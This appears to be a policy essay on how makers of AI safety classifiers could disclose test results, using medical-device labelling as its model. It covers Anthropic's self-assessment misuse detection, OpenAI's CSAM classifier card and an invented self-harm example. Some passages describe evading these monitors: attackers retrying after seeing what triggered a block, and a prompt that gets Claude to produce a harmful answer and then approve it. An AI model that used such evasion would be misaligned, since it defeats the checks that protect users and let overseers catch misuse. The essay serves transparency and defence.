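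A company could also meet the 90% target with a poor classifier. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company that knows it will be judged on sensitivity can raise it while letting every other measure get worse. A classifier that flagged every message would score 100%. The regulator therefore needs a second secret set, made up of harmless messages, and has to test the classifier on both sets at the same committed threshold.

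Keeping the test set secret makes a bad test harder to notice, since outsiders can examine neither the classifier nor the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and allowing more openness where the subject is less sensitive. A regulator could also publish a test set after retiring it, with personal details removed beforehand. Anyone could then check it against the fingerprint from before the test to confirm that these messages were used, and see that only 100 of them were hints.

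## What would medical-style disclosure look like for a safety classifier?

A cryptographic proof can establish that a classifier flagged 930 of 1,000 messages, but somebody still has to decide which messages belong in the test, what counts as a correct flag and who may read the result. Makers of medical software settle these matters in a set of documents, from the intended-use statement to reports of harm. Makers of safety classifiers could use most of the same documents, but would have to adapt them because people try to defeat classifiers, no laboratory test shows whether a conversation was harmful, companies alter classifiers within days, and one classifier may serve many products.

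### Intended use

The intended-use statement fits best, and Anthropic has published something close to one. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. They should allow benign work such as debugging. "Low-risk dual use" falls in between and includes scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It also lists subjects that these classifiers don't cover, such as cheating in computer games.

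An auditor could build a test from this list, but would have to report the low-risk group separately, because neither blocking nor answering those requests is clearly a mistake. Another boundary moves even if nobody edits the rules, because Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. A request that was out of bounds in July may become acceptable once a competitor releases a better model. The statement for the IDx-DR eye test names one camera and one group of patients. A classifier's statement would also need a date, the languages the classifier covers, and the action that a flag triggers.

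### Who decides what was harmful?

A pathologist can examine a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious lump is cancer. No similar test exists for a conversation, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question. Later events rarely show whether the classifier was right either, because the company seldom learns what a user went on to do, and someone who never harmed themselves may still have been in danger.

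The reference standard therefore has to be a documented judgement. The FDA is considering this approach for medical devices that use generative AI, whose open-ended answers raise a similar difficulty. According to Hall Render's description of the agency's August discussion paper, makers would choose the scoring rules, the expert adjudicators and the pass mark before testing. A classifier's developer could also make these choices before testing.

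AI companies often use models as judges. Anthropic has its models grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations, with people checking some of the grades. In October 2026 the company described a method for detecting misuse that was also measured against a model's judgments. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. These assessments were compared with those of "a stronger prompted classifier", a language model that follows written instructions for sorting content. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 the method caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

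The 78% measures how often two classifiers agree, although it looks like a sensitivity. In its 2007 statistical guidance for diagnostic tests, the FDA tells makers to call such a figure "positive percent agreement" when they have compared a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are truly harmful. The stronger classifier also flags 1,000, but only 800 of those are harmful, so it misses 200 harmful conversations and flags 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the same 1,000, which gives the 78%. It also flags 1% of the other 99,000, or 990.

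In the best case, all 780 shared flags are correct, and the 990 extra flags include the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment then catches 980 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, but the calculation counts 200 of its correct flags as false positives. In the worst case, the shared flags include all 200 of the stronger classifier's mistakes, and none of the extra flags are correct. Self-assessment then catches only 580. A reported sensitivity of 78% could therefore mean a true sensitivity anywhere from 58% to 98%.

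The two classifiers may also make the same mistakes. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a stronger Claude model and rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. If self-assessment is measured against that model or a close relative, training may have passed on the model's blind spots, and a harmful conversation that both classifiers miss doesn't lower the 78%. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, warns that a prompt that gets Claude to give a harmful answer may also get it to approve that answer.

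Agreement is still useful to Anthropic, which wants to know how well a check that takes little computing reproduces one that takes a lot. The Chinese article puts the extra computing at less than 2%, against almost a quarter for some separate safety models. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which is better evidence of its value than the 78%. To measure accuracy, Anthropic would need independent experts to judge random samples of conversations flagged by both classifiers, by only one and by neither. The FDA's paper makes the same point about medical AI, where an AI supervisor would also need testing.

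### Validation and subgroups

A safety classifier needs one study with ordinary users, like a medical study of cooperative patients, and a second in which skilled people attack it. For the first, a company can use what the FDA's paper calls shadow deployment, which means running the software in its real setting without acting on its output. The second can't produce a meaningful percentage, because attackers choose their own cases. The company should instead report how many people attacked the classifier, for how long, with what access and with what success.

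Anthropic's early results for a classifier that detects nuclear weapons questions show what a validation report has to add. In a test on synthetic conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons cases, produced no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all cases correctly. Since every error was a miss, the 5.2% of weapons cases it missed made up 3.8% of all cases, so about 73% of the test concerned weapons, whereas Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare in real use. The report should also give the number of harmless questions, because a small test can easily produce no false positives by luck.

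Reporting results by subgroup also suits safety classifiers. Language is the easiest subgroup to start with because a company can sort conversations by language without asking users for personal information. OpenAI reports that the latest version of its free moderation classifier is more accurate than the previous version across forty languages, but a developer in Warsaw can't learn from that comparison how many harmful messages in Polish the classifier misses.

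### OpenAI's label for an image classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse (CSAM). Vetted organizations can use it for free. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a medical label for a safety classifier. The card covers data, definitions, test results, intended uses and known limitations. It is the first for any classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes open-source safety tools and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier.

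OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such images, to train and test the classifier on restricted material from past cases. The classifier therefore probably has a firmer reference standard than most safety classifiers.

The most striking results concern race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. That means it missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. The researchers add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the groupings need improvement. ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on the youngest children. By reporting results for separate groups,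 OpenAI has gone further than most makers of medical AI, whose public summaries rarely do so.

The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own trial on uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including the same 200, raising precision from 20% to 38%. Precision would nearly double from any starting figure, so the comparison doesn't show what share of flags is correct.

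Results from early adopters are hard to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The first figure excludes less certain flags, and the second measures bans rather than confirmed images. The two companies may also have very different shares of abusive uploads.

OpenAI keeps the classifier's weights, and customers send images through an interface. Nobody can publish the test images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries, so outsiders can't simply repeat the test. The classifier's card calls for a shared independent benchmark. A heading in the card refers to "additional internal signals" for severe kinds of abuse, which suggests that OpenAI keeps some outputs for its own use. OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video. It could hold back the weights and images and still publish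 an unflattering error rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card warmly. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the praise isn't fully independent, though they also draw attention to the card's worst result.

The card exists partly because other organizations must decide how to use the classifier. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argues that model cards spread elsewhere in machine learning because hundreds of models were competing for developers, while child safety tools come from very few suppliers. A classifier built into Claude or ChatGPT has no separate buyers. The medical label therefore fits classifiers that one company supplies to another, but someone using a chatbot needs a much shorter notice, preferably when the classifier acts.

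### A self-harm classifier in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests a self-harm classifier on 7,000 conversations. Three clinicians have read each one and decided, by majority, that the user was at risk in 2,000 of them. The classifier flags 1,840 of those.

| Conversations | Flagged | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk, all languages | 1,840 of 2,000 | 92.0% | 90.7% to 93.1% |
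| At risk, Polish | 80 of 100 | 80.0% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| At risk, other languages | 1,760 of 1,900 | 92.6% | 91.4% to 93.7% |
| Not at risk | 50 of 5,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.3% |

The interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the Wilson method, which works well for small groups, gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

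The overall figure barely reflects the problem in Polish, because leaving Polish out would raise it by only 0.6 percentage points. With only 100 cases, the company can't tell where between 13% and 29% the classifier's miss rate for Polish speakers at risk lies. It can be confident that there is a gap, probably of 6 to 22 points. Estimating the Polish figure to within three points would take about 680 cases.

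The company can't put a single precision figure on the label if several products use the classifier. On the test set, 97% of flags are right. If 5% of conversations in a counselling app involve someone at risk, 83% of flags there would be right. At 0.2%, which might be the rate in a general chatbot, the figure falls to 16%, and at 0.01%, in a coding assistant, it falls below 1%. When only one flag in six is right, a chatbot could reasonably show a helpline number but not call the police. These calculations assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in every product, which they probably wouldn't be.

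### Updates within days

The medical change plan needs the most rewriting. The maker of a heart monitor can list next year's improvements, but a classifier's developer can't list jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Some changes also don't involve training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI has an internal model called Safety Reasoner that reads and applies a written policy, so the company can change its rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. Outside measurements therefore go out of date quickly, and *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which put harmless exam questions to Fable, warns about this at the top.

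A usable plan would set limits on test results but not on the changes a developer can make. The FDA's August paper describes a possible version for generative devices, in which the maker repeats its original tests after a change and compares the scores. A classifier's developer could release an urgent fix immediately and send the test results to a regulator within, say, two weeks. It should test before relaxing a rule, because a delay would inconvenience some users, while a mistake could let dangerous requests through.

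The plan has to state its limits exactly. Suppose the self-harm plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and an updated classifier catches 1,820 of the 2,000 test cases. Its estimated sensitivity is 91.0%, with a confidence interval from 89.7% to 92.2%, so the update passes if the limit applies to the estimate and fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. The net loss of 20 detections might also consist of 30 newly caught cases and 50 newly missed ones, which the company should examine before release. Part of the test set needs replacing regularly, or the developer will gradually tune the classifier to it.

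### Reports of harm

Medical-style incident reporting does not work for a classifier's ordinary misses, because an AI company rarely finds out how someone used an answer, and the victim may not know that AI was involved.

Failures of coverage are much easier to observe. If a classifier stops running or never covered some platform, the company can say exactly when and how many conversations were affected. Anthropic's account of its contractor platforms is a good model because it gives the duration, the cause, the number of exchanges and the results of a search for misuse. In a footnote that The Next Web found, Anthropic also admits that a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026. But Anthropic decided for itself whether and when to publish the account.

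Anthropic's regular threat reports show readers how some criminals work, but don't let them calculate how often the safeguards fail. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and introduces them as notable cases that "aren't typical misuse".

A public database of raw reports, like the FDA's, would also show attackers which methods work. A regulator should get the full reports quickly, and the public should get the number of reports immediately and a description of each problem once the company has fixed it.

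### Three versions of the file

For the invented self-harm classifier, a public summary could fit in a paragraph:

> This classifier looks for signs that users of our chat app may harm themselves. It reads text, and we have not tested it on voice messages. When it flags a message, the app shows a helpline number and does not alert anyone. We tested it in May on 7,000 conversations, which three outside clinicians judged. It flagged 1,840 of the 2,000 that showed a risk (92.0%, interval 90.7% to 93.1%) and 50 of the 5,000 that did not (1.0%, interval 0.8% to 1.3%). In Polish it flagged only 80 of 100 (interval 71.1% to 86.7%), so we advise against relying on it there. We estimate that about one flag in six is right in everyday use.

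Existing public statements are often vaguer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Users can use that ranking to choose between the models, but they can't tell how often any of them blocks a harmless request.

The auditor's file would contain the conversations, the clinicians' votes, the full rules, the scores and the threshold. It would also include random samples from live traffic and a list of every platform where people can reach the model, showing whether the classifier runs there. Only someone with the votes would notice if a company inflated its detection rate by dropping disputed cases. Suppose all three clinicians agreed about 1,640 of the 2,000 people at risk, and the classifier flagged 1,558 of those (95%) but only 282 of the 360 disputed cases (78%). A company that dropped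 the disputed cases as "unclear" could advertise a rate of 95% instead of 92%.

A regulator would receive the auditor's uncut report, the results for each version, the incident reports, and the company's reasons for its threshold and for everything it removed from the public summary. The regulator would also need to know which products use the classifier. If a supplier provides the classifier to several companies, the supplier could submit one confidential file for all of them, as in the FDA's master file system. The regulator wouldn't normally need thousands of conversations with people in distress, though it should be able to ask for them. Anthropic has already given government testers much of this material, so companies can produce it.

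### Who should see what

The table shows how the same reasoning applies to other classifiers. A vetted researcher is an outsider whom the company or a public body has approved for deeper testing.

| Information | Affected user | Public | Vetted researcher | Auditor | Regulator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and possible actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attackers already expect safeguards, and users need to plan |
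| Action in a particular case | Yes | Totals | Totals | Samples | On request | The user can contest a mistake, but the conversation is private |
| Full written rules | Summary | Summary | Yes, without hazardous passages | Yes | Yes | Experts can find gaps, but so can attackers |
| Overall error rates and test method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An average doesn't identify a particular miss |
| False positives by group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People learn whether the classifier treats them worse |
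| Misses by language or topic | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone seeking a weapon can switch language |
| Test cases | No | After retirement, if safe | Samples | Yes | On request | Developers could train on published cases |
| Scores and threshold | No | No | Yes, with limited queries | Yes | Yes | Scores show an attacker whether a change has helped |
| Live traffic | Own conversations | No | No | Random samples | On request | Errors in use are visible only here, but so are private lives |
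| Weights | No | No | No | On company premises, if needed | If outputs can't settle a dispute | A copy allows unlimited private attacks |
| Changes and incidents | If affected | Summary, with details after a fix | Details after a fix | Yes | At once | Early details would expose open gaps |

Whether to publish a classifier's miss rate for each language depends on the type of harm, because different people would use the figure. A Polish charity or a worried parent needs to know if a self-harm classifier is unreliable in Polish, and few people at risk would choose a language to avoid being shown a helpline number. For a weapons classifier, the same figure would mostly help attackers.

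Notifying affected users is harder when a classifier flags requests without blocking them. According to the Chinese article on self-assessment, using the method to block requests in real time would have cut attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Telling users about every background flag would give attackers the same information, so the duty to notify should begin when the company acts against the account.

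Some of those actions are serious. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, counts two conversations that Anthropic voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks, with no published threshold for doing so. A company could publish what kinds of danger lead it to report a conversation and how many reports it makes each year without alerting anyone under investigation.

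The researcher column has the least precedent. OpenAI vets organizations before giving them access to its image classifier, but it requires them to have a way to review flagged content and report it to the national clearing house. A platform with a moderation team can do this, but the requirement would exclude many academics who want to measure the classifier's errors. A public body could run a separate access scheme for them.

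### Objections from both sides

People who work on safeguards could object that disclosures that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, a change log might show that a company improved its biology classifier in one language on 3 May. An attacker could then try that language on a rival's product, which may have the same weakness. Approving more researchers also increases the number of people who might leak rules or scores. Delayed and less specific logs would reduce the first risk, and limits on queries would reduce the second, but some of each risk would remain.

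OpenAI's figures on race are a harder case because an offender could use them to learn which images are more likely to get through. An offender can't change who is in an existing picture as easily as a chatbot user can translate a request, but could still choose which pictures to upload. Publishing the figures also shows organizations that use the classifier where they need other checks, and puts pressure on OpenAI to close the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research from other areas of image recognition where greater transparency reduced racial bias. Nobody yet knows whether this card will have that effect, and the case for publishing will weaken if the gap is still there in a year.

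Critics could object that the scheme relies too much on people the companies pay. An auditor under contract to the company would see everything that could embarrass it, while the public would see only totals and averages. Affected users would learn that a classifier had acted but not its score or the full rule, which would make it hard to appeal. Letting them appeal to someone who can see both would help more than publishing the score and rule, as long as that person doesn't report to the team that set the threshold.

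Disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism and liability keeps developers from publishing, and ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers". OpenAI now has a bad figure on the public record, while other suppliers may have worse unpublished ones. ROOST's moderation tool, Coop, puts mild pressure on suppliers by displaying a model card for every outside classifier, with empty fields if the supplier has published nothing. A law requiring all suppliers to start disclosing on the same day would work better.

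Such a duty would be expensive for small companies. If the three clinicians in the example each spent five minutes on each of the 7,000 conversations, they would need 1,750 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one person. A large AI company can easily afford that. A start-up that installs someone else's classifier could rely mostly on the supplier's study and pay only to check a sample of flagged and unflagged messages from its own users.
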